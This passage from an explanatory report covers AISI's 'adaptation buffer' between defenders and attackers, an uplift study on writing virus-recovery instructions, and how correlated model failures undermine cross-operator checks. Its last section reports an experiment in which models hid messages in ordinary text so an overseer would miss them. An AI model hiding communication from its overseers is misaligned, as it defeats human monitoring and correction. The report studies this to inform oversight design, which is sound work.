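Small operators usually get new capabilities later than the largest developers, so defenders may have better models than most attackers. AISI calls the time between defenders learning of a capability and malicious users getting it an "adaptation buffer". Strong safeguards on the most capable models can lengthen this period. But AISI notes that the cost of developing a given capability falls quickly, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every system with that capability has safeguards.

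The estimates for open-weight models suggest a buffer of roughly four to seven months on cyber tasks. This could be long enough to find and fix many software flaws if defenders can use the strongest models during that time, but it may be too short for a hospital or water company that takes years to replace old equipment.

Having a better model helps defenders most in a direct contest, such as detecting fraud. It helps them less when an older model is already good enough to assist with something dangerous. In an AISI study, non-experts used either frontier models or only the internet to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions. Writing such instructions is much easier than carrying them out, and the study concerned human misuse, not misaligned AI. But older models remain just as helpful for this task after newer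 ones are released. If a capability is dangerous in itself, a six-month lag only delays the danger by six months, unless defenders use that time to reduce it.

### Operators that check one another

With many operators, one company's AI can check another's work, and an operator that notices a dangerous system can warn the others. Both safeguards work best if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose a buyer asks three operators to check a contract, and each one's model misses a hidden trap 10% of the time. All three miss it in 1 case out of 1,000 if the models fail independently, but in 1 case out of 10 if the operators use the same model and it always fails on the same contracts.

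The buyer sees three confident approvals in both cases. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a failure shared by every agent can look exactly like genuine agreement.

Agents might also hide things from the systems that check them. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to hide a message in ordinary-looking text so that a second model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. An overseer can therefore read every message between two operators' agents and still miss some of what they communicate, though the experiment doesn't show that agents would hide messages without being told to.
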